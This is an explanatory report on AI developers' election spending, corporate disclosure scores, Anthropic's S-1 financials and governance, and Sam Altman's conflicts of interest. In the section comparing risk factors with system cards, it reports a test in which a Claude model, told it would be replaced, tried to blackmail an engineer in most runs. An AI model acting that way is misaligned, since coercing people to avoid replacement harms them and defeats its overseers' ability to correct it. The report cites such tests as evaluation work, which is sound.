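The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act. He lost the 23 June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports, citing CNBC, that Think Big spent $8.3 million opposing Bores and that Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him.

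| Step | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Committee that spent the money | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Amount | $8.3 million | About $15 million |
| Transfer shown in first-quarter reports | $5 million from Leading the Future | $740,000 from Public First PAC |
| Main original donors a voter could name | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | None shown for most of the money |

A voter could trace the money spent against Bores to individual donors well before polling day. The donors CNBC names had given by the end of 2025, and super PACs had to file their year-end reports by 31 January. The reports also showed Leading the Future sending money to Think Big.

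Leading the Future pools its donations, so the records don't show whose money paid for which advertisement. One reasonable method is to divide the spending in proportion to what each donor gave. Andreessen and Horowitz provided about two-thirds of Leading the Future's receipts up to October, so their share of the $8.3 million would be about $5.5 million. The Brockmans' share would be at most $2.8 million. Both estimates assume that all of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future.

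The money for Bores was much harder to trace. By the end of March, Jobs and Democracy had spent only about $470,000 supporting him, so almost all of the $15 million came later. It received $740,000 from Public First PAC, but that is another committee, so the transfer doesn't identify the original donor. Axios reported gifts from a few Anthropic and Adobe employees, but these went to Defending Our Values, the Republican committee. Voters knew that Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million, but not whether any of it had reached this race.

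A later report could have filled part of the gap. A super PAC that files quarterly must also report 12 days before a primary in which it is newly spending, covering everything up to 20 days before the vote. For this primary, the report was due on 11 June and covered activity through 3 June. Jobs and Democracy's report is the first place to look for more names, but voters could not have learned from it about gifts made after 3 June. The date of Amodei's $1 million gift matters for the same reason.

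In this race, voters could learn more about who funded the side that wanted lighter regulation than about who funded the side that campaigns for transparency. Neither side's spending is a simple guide to its policy positions. Leading the Future supported the final RAISE Act, after the governor had obtained weaker reporting rules and penalties, but still opposed Bores because he had pushed for a tougher version.

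### Reconciling the published totals

News outlets have published several totals for AI election spending in 2026.

| Count | Period | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, July | To the end of June | Two main networks | At least $44 million |
| Sledge | Primaries | Two main networks | $50.7 million |
| CNBC, October | To 20 October | Primaries and general election | $78.5 million |
| Tech Influence Watch | Whole cycle, as reported on 5 November | 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |

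CNBC's October total is $78.5 million, but its parts, as UA.News reports them, add up to about $73 million. Leading the Future's network spent about $26 million in primaries and $8 million in the general election, while groups favouring stronger safeguards spent $32.1 million and $6.9 million.

The missing $5.5 million probably lies outside the primaries. The two primary figures add up to $58.1 million, or 74% of $78.5 million, which matches the share CNBC gives for primaries. The missing money could be general election spending by groups outside the two camps, or spending on special elections. Until CNBC's full breakdown settles the question, $73 million is the right total for comparing the two camps, and $78.5 million for AI groups as a whole.

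Sledge's total of $50.7 million for the primaries is $7.4 million lower than CNBC's $58.1 million. About $2 million of the difference comes from the Bores race, where Sledge counts $21.3 million and CNBC's figures add up to $23.3 million. Some of the rest may come from CNBC including more groups. Sledge counted only the two main networks, while CNBC's category of groups favouring stronger safeguards could include others besides Public First.

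The October and November totals probably don't measure the same thing, even though they are almost identical. CNBC's October total would have grown if it had counted through polling day, because Leading the Future's general election spending rose to about $10 million by the end of the campaign, according to WIRED's figure in Stan. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, must therefore have used a somewhat different list of committees or races for its November total.

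Late spending can also change conclusions about strategy. Sledge reported five days before the vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, but two super PACs in Leading the Future's network ended up spending $4.8 million on the South Carolina Senate race alone.

Anyone who needs an exact total can calculate it from the FEC's independent expenditure records, using a fixed list of committees and end date. Payments reported in 24-hour and 48-hour notices appear again in the periodic reports, so adding the two together would count them twice. The post-election reports, due on 3 December, are the best source for donors who gave late in the campaign.

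### Meta and Musk

Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Their spending is easy to attribute because Meta funds them directly, but it is harder to find. The committees concentrate on state elections, so state agencies, not the FEC, hold much of the record. None of the four totals above covers state races. A reader who searches only federal records could wrongly conclude that Meta stayed out of the elections.

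Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and through it xAI, gives mainly in his own name. Federal records show he spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 elections. A larger reported figure, above $440 million, is unconfirmed and probably covers more than one election. Anyone using it should first add up the contributions recorded in his name, establish which period the figure covers, and check whether it includes state races. The larger figure can't fairly be compared with what Anthropic or Leading the Future's donors gave for 2026 alone.

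Musk's motives for giving are also harder to connect to AI. He owns large stakes in companies that make cars and rockets and run a social network, and many of his gifts support a party or president rather than a position on AI. Brockman, by contrast, gave to Leading the Future, a committee whose stated purpose is AI policy.

### A rule of attribution

A simple, narrow rule attributes to a company only money that the company itself paid to a body that may spend it on elections. A broad rule also counts the company's gifts, even restricted ones, to politically active non-profits, and personal gifts by its founders, executives and controlling owners. The table applies both rules to the four cases.

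| Developer | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Payments to its own super PACs | The same, plus insiders' gifts |
| Anthropic | Nothing shown | At least $41 million |
| OpenAI | Nothing shown | Up to about $26 million to Leading the Future by 14 October |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Nothing shown | Musk's gifts, roughly $290 million for 2024 alone |

Under the narrow rule, Meta comes first whatever the exact amount, because it is the only one of the four whose company money is known to have gone to super PACs. Under the broad rule, SpaceX comes first by a wide margin if the period includes 2024. For 2026 alone, its rank depends on Musk's total, which is missing. Anthropic also moves ahead of OpenAI under this rule, mainly because of $40 million that Anthropic says may not be spent on elections.

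Some reporting also associates OpenAI with spending by its investors, but this is too broad for a fair comparison. Investment firms often back several competing developers, so the same donation would count toward each developer's total, and a company can't stop its investors from donating. Counting everything that Leading the Future received would raise OpenAI's figure to as much as $76 million and put it ahead of Anthropic again.

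The case for counting executives' gifts is stronger. A company's president may benefit from the same policies as the company, and giving personally avoids the ban on political donations by federal contractors. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that tracks corporate political spending, has argued that boards should consider the effect on a company's reputation when executives' political activity overlaps with its business. His comment appears on the Center's website, alongside its *Corporate Underwriters and the Democracy Gap*. But executives are also citizens with their own views, and may disagree with each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, while the company's president was one of the biggest donors.

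The narrow rule is better for a company's own figure because it depends least on guesses about motive. Personal gifts belong in a second column under the donor's name, and gifts to non-profits in a third, with any restrictions stated. Readers can then see that Anthropic and OpenAI both have a zero in the first column, but for very different reasons. The search for personal gifts has to cover every committee each donor gave to, including party super PACs, or the second column will understate giving by donors who avoid groups obviously connected to AI.

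### The CPA-Zicklin Index

The *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025) measures how well large US companies disclose and oversee their political spending. The Center for Political Accountability (CPA) produces the index with the Zicklin Center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Researchers score companies on 24 indicators of disclosure, policy and oversight, using only what each company publishes on its website. Companies see their preliminary scores before publication and can discuss them with the CPA.

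A "yes" earns full points, a partial answer earns half, and a "no" earns nothing. The total, out of 70, is converted to a percentage. The first nine indicators cover disclosure and are worth 36 points. One indicator, on whether the company allows political giving only through an employee-funded PAC, carries no points.

| Company | 2025 score | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 97.1% | No board committee approves the spending |
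| Meta | 97.1% | Same |
| Microsoft | 85.7% | Mainly payments on ballot measures |
| Amazon | 82.9% | Mainly incomplete disclosure of payments to trade associations and non-profits |

All four scores are well above the average of 60.4% for the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies. But the scores cover only political spending from a company's own funds. They leave out lobbying, employees' donations to company PACs, and gifts by executives, so Musk and Brockman could each give any amount without changing a company's score.

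A company can also earn full points for a policy against a type of spending, even though it has nothing to disclose. Meta got full points on independent expenditures because it has a policy against making them directly. Gifts to super PACs fall under a different indicator, on payments to political organisations. Meta can therefore fund committees that buy election advertisements and still keep full points for not buying them itself. The 2025 scores also came out too early, in November 2025, to cover Meta's disclosure of the new super PACs, and they appear to rest largely on companies' reports about 2024.

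Only one indicator, worth two of the 70 points, covers where money goes after the first recipient. It measures whether a company discloses the payments made by the trade associations and non-profits it supports, which would be the most useful thing to know about a gift like Anthropic's. Microsoft and Amazon got no points, while Alphabet and Meta got both by restricting how such groups may use the companies' money. The Center also has a stricter voluntary code that requires companies to find out and publish where their contributions end up. Only four S&P 500 companies follow it, and none is an AI developer.

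OpenAI is not in the index because it is privately held. The 2025 edition covers companies in the S&P 500 in April 2025 or the broader Russell 1000 that June, when Anthropic and SpaceX were still private. The Center's website has a banner for a 2026 index, but the 2025 scores appear to be the latest available. A 2026 edition would probably still omit Anthropic, because it listed only in November.

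The Center credits Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon with a detailed, public policy on political spending. To earn that credit, a policy must state what kinds of spending the company permits and how managers and the board oversee it. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, an assessor has to check each company's website against the same standard. Anthropic's published terms for its gifts to Public First Action are useful but aren't a policy, because they cover particular payments and don't set rules for future ones.

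### Pressure from shareholders

Companies often improve their disclosure after shareholders ask them to. In the 2025 index, companies that had reached an agreement with shareholders averaged 79.0%, those that shareholders had approached without reaching an agreement averaged 65.1%, and the rest averaged 47.1%. Shareholders tend to approach larger companies, which also score higher, but the Center found that the relationship held after accounting for size. The agreements still may not have caused the difference, since a company already inclined to disclose is more likely to agree.

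The Center's shareholder partners propose that companies disclose their political spending and have the board oversee it. *2026 Proxy Season* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2026) reports that the partners filed this proposal at 29 companies in the 2026 season. Ten companies agreed to adopt some or all of it. Twelve proposals went to a vote and received 31.7% support on average, down from 41% a year earlier. A change in SEC practice had made it easier for companies to exclude proposals on their own authority, but only six of the 29 did so. One shareholder sued, and the company settled by agreeing to adopt part of the proposal.

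EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2026, based on data from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. The Center's average covers only the 12 votes on its own proposal, so Broadridge may have counted a different set. Neither figure shows how shareholders would vote at a particular AI company.

Shareholder pressure is likely to be weakest at the newly listed developers. Musk at SpaceX and the founders at Anthropic hold enough votes to defeat any proposal they oppose. Outside shareholders at either company can use a proposal to question management publicly, but they can't force an answer. OpenAI has no public shareholders who could file a proposal.

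## Reading what companies tell investors

In an S-1, a company must describe its business and main risks, explain its results, and disclose its accounts, executpay, largest shareholders, legal disputes and dealings with insiders. It also attaches its most important contracts as exhibits. Once listed, it files an annual report with audited accounts (Form 10-K), quarterly reports with unaudited ones (Form 10-Q), and a short notice of certain important events (Form 8-K), usually within four business days. Anthropic's first 10-K, due by the end of March 2027, will contain its first audited figures for 2026.

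A company can amend its S-1 several times before it sells shares, so a quotation from one needs a date. Anthropic filed its first amendment a week after the original (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

| Date in 2026 | Step | New information |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First public S-1 | Accounts to 30 June; blanks for the price, number of shares and total compute commitments |
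| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | Accounts to 30 September; total compute commitments; new text on AI-accelerated research |
| By 18 November | Later versions | Price range; run rate at 31 October |
| 18 November | SEC declares the registration effective | Final price of $83 a share |

Even the size of the offering depends on the date. Press reports on the day of pricing put it at $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private sale of shares to other companies. The banks then used their option to buy more shares, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed at 1.127 billion shares. At $83 each, that comes to $93.5 billion, or about $119.5 billion with the private sale.

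### Liability and the purpose of risk factors

The Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, such as an S-1, contained a false statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. Investors who bought the registered shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't. Investors who sue over a later 10-K or 10-Q usually have to prove intent or recklessness. This makes a false statement in an S-1 riskier for a company than the same statement in almost any other document it publishes.

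The SEC reviews an S-1 but doesn't vouch for it. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the SEC has not judged the filing's "accuracy or adequacy".

The section on risk factors informs investors and also protects the company, because someone who bought shares after reading a warning can't easily claim that the company hid the danger. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every harm they can think of, but little reason to estimate how likely each one is. The main limit is that a company may not describe a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Alphabet because it had reported no material changes to its risk factors after discovering a security flaw in Google+, its social network.

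### Anthropic's profits and losses

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but the press reported several very different figures for its profit or loss. The adjusted figure below comes from Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*, and the cash flow figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Measure, first half of 2026 | Amount | What it measures |
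|---|---|---|
| Net result | $80.7 billion loss | Everything, including changes in the value of what the company owes |
| Operating result | $0.7 billion loss | Revenue minus the costs of running the business |
| Adjusted operating result | $1.6 billion profit | The same, without costs that Anthropic chooses to exclude |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion inflow | Cash received minus cash paid |

Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, came from changes in the fair value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. If a company owes $1 billion on notes that convert into shares worth $3 billion, it records a $2 billion loss although it has paid nothing. Anthropic's notes became worth more because its valuation rose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the same charge at $34.3 billion for 2025, up from $5.4 billion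 the year before and $1 billion in 2023. The charge reflects a real loss for other shareholders, whose stakes shrink when noteholders convert, but it doesn't measure whether customers' payments cover Anthropic's costs.

The fair-value change explains most, but not all, of the difference between the net and operating losses. Subtracting that $72.4 billion from the net loss still leaves a loss of $8.3 billion, about 12 times the operating loss. Roughly $7.7 billion of this must come from other non-operating items, which a reader should look up in the income statement before calling the $8.3 billion the cost of running the business.

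Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, citing its cash flow. That fairly describes its cash position, but by the usual accounting rules Anthropic made an operating loss in the half-year. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. The short-term compute is harder to exclude, because Anthropic needed it to serve customers and train models.

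These 2026 figures come from interim accounts, which Rijo notes are unaudited. The latest full year with audited accounts is 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. Anthropic has also changed auditors, and its exhibits include a letter from the former one. In such a letter, the former auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account of the change, so the letter is worth reading.

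### Checking a run rate against revenue

In May, Anthropic announced a run rate of over $47 billion. Its second-quarter revenue turned out to be $11.56 billion. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four roughly gives the annual pace in the middle of the quarter, which here is $46.2 billion in mid-May. Anthropic was growing quickly, so a rate calculated near the end of May should be slightly higher, which fits the company's claim well.

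Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion allows a second check. It gives an annual pace of $67.8 billion, while the run rate was $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The September figure is again plausible. But it is only about 5% above the quarter's annual pace, which suggests that growth had slowed by the end of the quarter, since revenue for the whole quarter was 47% higher than in the previous one.

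Run rates are more misleading when someone mistakes them for revenue. In June the website Your AI Reference (2026) gave Anthropic's revenue for the previous year as $10 billion, more than twice the $4.6 billion in the company's accounts. The $10 billion was most likely a run rate from late in that year.

Two companies may also count revenue differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic records fees to such partners as a cost, so its revenue apparently includes them. A rival with identical sales would report less revenue if it left such fees out.

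None of these checks is possible for OpenAI. Its $50 billion run rate for November comes from unnamed people, and the company has published neither a definition nor quarterly accounts to compare it with. The figure may well be accurate, since Bloomberg's earlier report of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, was within 1% of the $16.96 billion in the amended filing. But OpenAI's investors have no claim against the company if a newspaper's figure is wrong. It is best to keep the two companies' figures in separate columns until OpenAI publishes its own S-1.

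### Four totals for compute commitments

Anthropic's first S-1 described its total compute commitments as "more than $" followed by a blank. Journalists' own totals differed widely. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* had totaled announced and reported deals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the contracts in the filing.

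| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $417 billion | Outlook Business | Future minimum payment obligations in the first S-1 |
| $517 billion | The Information | Deals over 11 months |
| Roughly $800 billion | Tom's Hardware | The outlet's own sum of chip and computing contracts |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, Amendment No. 1 | Purchase commitments and leases signed by early November |

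The lowest figure probably comes from the notes to the accounts, which list payments a company was already obliged to make as of the date of the accounts. It would leave out contracts signed later and any spending above the minimum. Totals also depend on whether they include estimates. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for extra capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, and that item alone changes a total by more than $100 billion. The $895.4 billion is the best figure to quote, because Anthropic calculated it and is liable for it. "Substantially all" of it is for compute and infrastructure, so a little is for other things.

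Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that these commitments run to 2045 and that Anthropic largely cannot back out of them. They list $121.3 billion for Google, $120.5 billion for SpaceX, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Together these are less than half of the total, so anyone studying Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers has to look at the less famous ones too.

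The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. The SpaceX contract looked much looser in June. Your AI Reference, citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Three years at that price comes to about $45 billion, so the $120.5 billion must cover a longer or larger arrangement. If the 90-day exit still applies, very little of that sum is a firm obligation, so it is better to write "up to $120.5 billion" until someone has checked the exit clause.

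Anthropic needs further growth to pay for these deals. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter, but only about 1.3 times the October figure. Much of its income depends on how much customers use its models each month, while the commitments last for years. Anthropic also warns that some suppliers rely on outside financing and may deliver late, deliver less or charge more if they lose it.

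### When a supplier is also a shareholder

The SEC requires a company to describe any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of any class of voting shares, and their immediate families. The rule covers quite small dealings, such as a job for a director's sister. It doesn't cover executives' holdings in other private companies unless those companies do business with the filing company.

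The related-party section can also miss some very large dealings. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but its shares carry no votes and it has no director or observer on the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Google's shares are also non-voting. Either company could therefore own far more than 5% of Anthropic without being a related person under the SEC's test. Accounting standards use a separate definition that includes anyone with significant influence over a company, but deciding who has that influence requires judgement. It is worth searching the whole filing for each supplier's name, because the related-party section could leave out the most important relationships.

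Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and might favour their own models. Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's investment can return to it as payment for computing power. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports that Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the November private sale, and that AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also took part. Circular deals can still pay for real chips and serve real customers, but they are risky because Anthropic's funding, supply and sales all depend on the fortunes of the same few companies.

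The contracts show this more clearly than the prospectus summary does. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) examines 33 exhibits. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic blacked out the price of each group of chips and the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's funding. SEC rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and not material. Investors can therefore see how the deals work but can't judge whether Anthropic got a good price.

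Press figures for Amazon's investment in Anthropic conflict, though some of the differences may come from definitions. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion and may invest another $20 billion. Bloomberg's figures, published in Hindustan Times, are about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more. Both total $33 billion, so the outlets may disagree only on whether one $5 billion instalment has been paid. Bloomberg calculates Amazon's stake at about 9%, while Sostav reports 14.7%. Amazon's contract caps the stake at 12%. Bloomberg counts all the shares that would exist if everyone converted their notes and used their options. On that wider count, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, against $1.1 trillion for existing shares alone. A stake of 14.7% of existing shares would be about 10.8% on the wider count, below the cap. The final prospectus should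 show which count the cap uses.

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI and may receive as much money from Anthropic as Google does. But a large contract with a rival is a related-party transaction only if the rival, or someone connected with it, meets the legal test, and the published terms of the deal don't show that SpaceX does. Dependence on a rival is still a serious business risk, because SpaceX could gain from cutting off supply or raising prices. That risk belongs under its own heading in any assessment.

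### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic separates votes from ownership by using five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total, through a single share | No |
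| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders therefore keep a majority of votes on general matters even if they sell most of their ordinary shares. They have already sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, at $83 each, for almost $2 billion (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities can't revoke.

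The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to balance this power. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. The founders' votes decide only the three board seats the trust doesn't fill, so on paper the founders can't appoint a majority. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also doubts that the trust, though a reasonable governance body, is really an AI safety body.

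The trust and founder agreements are among the exhibits, so readers can check the rules for removing trustees or changing their powers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, whether or not the trust turns out to be independent. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which lets it opt out of some requirements for independent directors. Its yearly proxy statement to shareholders will show whether it does.

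### Comparing risk factors with system cards

Anthropic's 26 October S-1 lists 18 summary risks, including that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). That wording covers almost any misbehaviour, and an investor can't tell from it how likely such behaviour is.

Anthropic's system cards are much more specific. In one test in the Claude 4 system card, from May 2025, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when it had been told that the new model shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in real use. But the card gives a behaviour, a condition and a rate, so someone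 can repeat the test with a newer model. The risk factor covers what misbehaviour could cost the company, which the card largely leaves out. It's useful to look in the company's newest card for a test that matches each general warning in its S-1. A warning with no matching test points either to legal caution or to a gap in the testing.

Statements about the present deserve more attention than those with "may" or "could". In its November amendment, Anthropic added that internal estimates show it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This means AI may soon speed up Anthropic's research enough to trigger extra safety rules. Despite the "may", the statement discloses what the company currently believes. It wasn't in the version filed a week earlier, and comparing successive versions of an S-1 is an easy way to find such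 passages. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* also reports from the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

Anthropic also warns that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports a warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The company also warns that a political backlash could bring stricter regulation or lose it government business. Its lobbying reports and gifts to Public First Action show how it is trying to influence that risk.

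Before Anthropic filed its S-1, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* asked how lawyers would disclose that a company's product might end civilisation. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic is playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Another explanation is that securities lawyers write about losses to shareholders, and extinction is hard to describe in those terms. Either way, the S-1 is a poor guide to how dangerous Anthropic thinks its technology is, and a company that discusses existential risk fully elsewhere shouldn't lose points for leaving it out of its risk factors.

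### Developers inside larger groups

Listed groups report results by segment. Under US accounting rules, these segments generally follow how top managers divide the business, so a group that doesn't run its AI developer as a separate unit doesn't have to publish separate accounts for it.

SpaceX's filings are useful for understanding xAI's computing business, but less so for its models. The June contract alone would bring SpaceX $15 billion a year from Anthropic for the use of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built. xAI also owns the social network X, which sells advertising. A revenue figure for SpaceX's AI business could combine rent from a competitor, advertising and sales of xAI's own model, Grok, so growth in that figure wouldn't show that more people were paying for Grok. Readers need a breakdown by source. If SpaceX doesn't provide one, they should treat any figure for Grok's revenue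 as an outside estimate.

Alphabet's AI is spread even more widely across its accounts. Income from Gemini, its main family of models, can appear under Google Services when a consumer subscribes and under Google Cloud when a business pays to use it. Alphabet puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a separate category, "Alphabet-level activities". That category is the closest thing in the accounts to a figure for Google DeepMind, but it also includes other shared costs. DeepMind's British company files its own accounts in the UK. Most of its income comes from other parts of Alphabet, so these accounts reveal more about costs and staff than about customers.

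Meta divides its business into Family of Apps, which includes Facebook and Instagram, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and glasses. Most of its AI work falls under Family of Apps. If better AI makes advertising more profitable, Meta reports the benefit as advertising revenue, and nobody outside the company can separate it from the effects of more users or higher prices.

Group accounts can make a company's AI business look stronger because a rival is doing well. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter. The same rise in Anthropic's valuation produced huge losses in Anthropic's own accounts, and neither figure shows how many customers paid for an AI model.

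## Checking conflicts of interest outside the securities filings

The related-party rules cover only companies that have listed their shares or are about to. To check a private developer, an outside evaluator or a non-profit that grades developers, a reader has to work from tax returns, court exhibits, contracts and announcements.

A person has an interest if they stand to gain or lose from a decision. They disclose it by telling someone who can act on the information, recuse themselves by stepping aside from the decision, and divest by giving the interest up, for example by selling their shares. A person can do one of these without the others. A director can disclose a shareholding and still vote on a deal that would raise its value, and a director who recuses themselves but keeps the shares still gains if colleagues approve the deal.

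Having an interest isn't wrongdoing either. Delaware law allows a company to deal with a director's other business if informed, disinterested directors approve the deal or if its terms are fair to the company. Four questions help establish what happened in a particular case.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Who owes a duty, and to whom? | A director's duty to the company, an evaluator's contract, a grader's promise to readers |
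| What is the interest worth? | The size of the stake, and how much this decision could change its value |
| Who knew about it, and when? | Separate dates for the board, the people affected and the public |
| Who decided? | The people who proposed, negotiated and approved the deal |

### Sam Altman's outside holdings

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds no direct equity in the company and earns a reported salary of about $76,000 a year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Most of his wealth comes from other investments. In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyer showed a court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) gives the holdings' values at the end of 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments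 company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

The table covers the three companies that the lawyer asked about in most detail. It also draws on GeekWire, which followed Altman's testimony.

| Company | Altman's stake | Business with OpenAI | His account of his role | Has he given up the interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | About a third of the company | Agreements on future power in 2024 and March 2026 | Recused from the 2024 deal "on both sides" | Left the board in March 2026, kept the shares |
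| Reddit | Over $600 million when it listed in 2024 | $200 million data deal in May 2024 | Took part in talks; board approved final terms | Sold by the end of 2025 |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | — | No sale reported |

The size of a deal is a poor measure of the conflict of interest it creates. If the Cerebras deal had doubled that company's value, Altman would have gained $3.2 million. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cites press reports that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a twentieth of the size of the Cerebras deal, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Reuters puts Helion's earlier valuation at $5.4 billion. At the higher valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion, a paper gain of about $9 billion.

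Altman's recusal was also only partial. He testified that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", but also that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. A chief executive who recommends a supplier to the board has already influenced the outcome, even if he takes no part in the final decision. In his defence, the board knew enough to have him step aside, it was free to refuse, and OpenAI has never bought any power from Helion. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from the potential deal and had left Helion's board so that the companies could explore partnerships.

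On Reddit, Altman said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He called the arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal". But someone who negotiates a deal hasn't recused themselves in the ordinary sense, so an assessor should record this as board approval with the interested person taking part.

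When Altman steps aside from a decision, the person who makes it instead may also have a conflict. The House Oversight Committee notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backs and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Brockman decided on a deal with one of those companies, Altman's absence would remove only part of the conflict. A reader therefore needs the names of the people who approved each deal.

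### OpenAI's policy and its tax returns

OpenAI's non-profit parent files Form 990, a public tax return with questions about governance. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the non-profit answered that it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, that officers and directors must disclose their interests every year, and that it regularly monitors and enforces compliance. The explanations in Schedule O, an attachment, are more informative than these yes-or-no answers. In the 2021 return, OpenAI explained in one sentence that it monitors compliance by having the secretary remind board members and officers of the policy each year and answer their questions. Such reminders are useful, but they aren't a way to find out whether anyone left something out.

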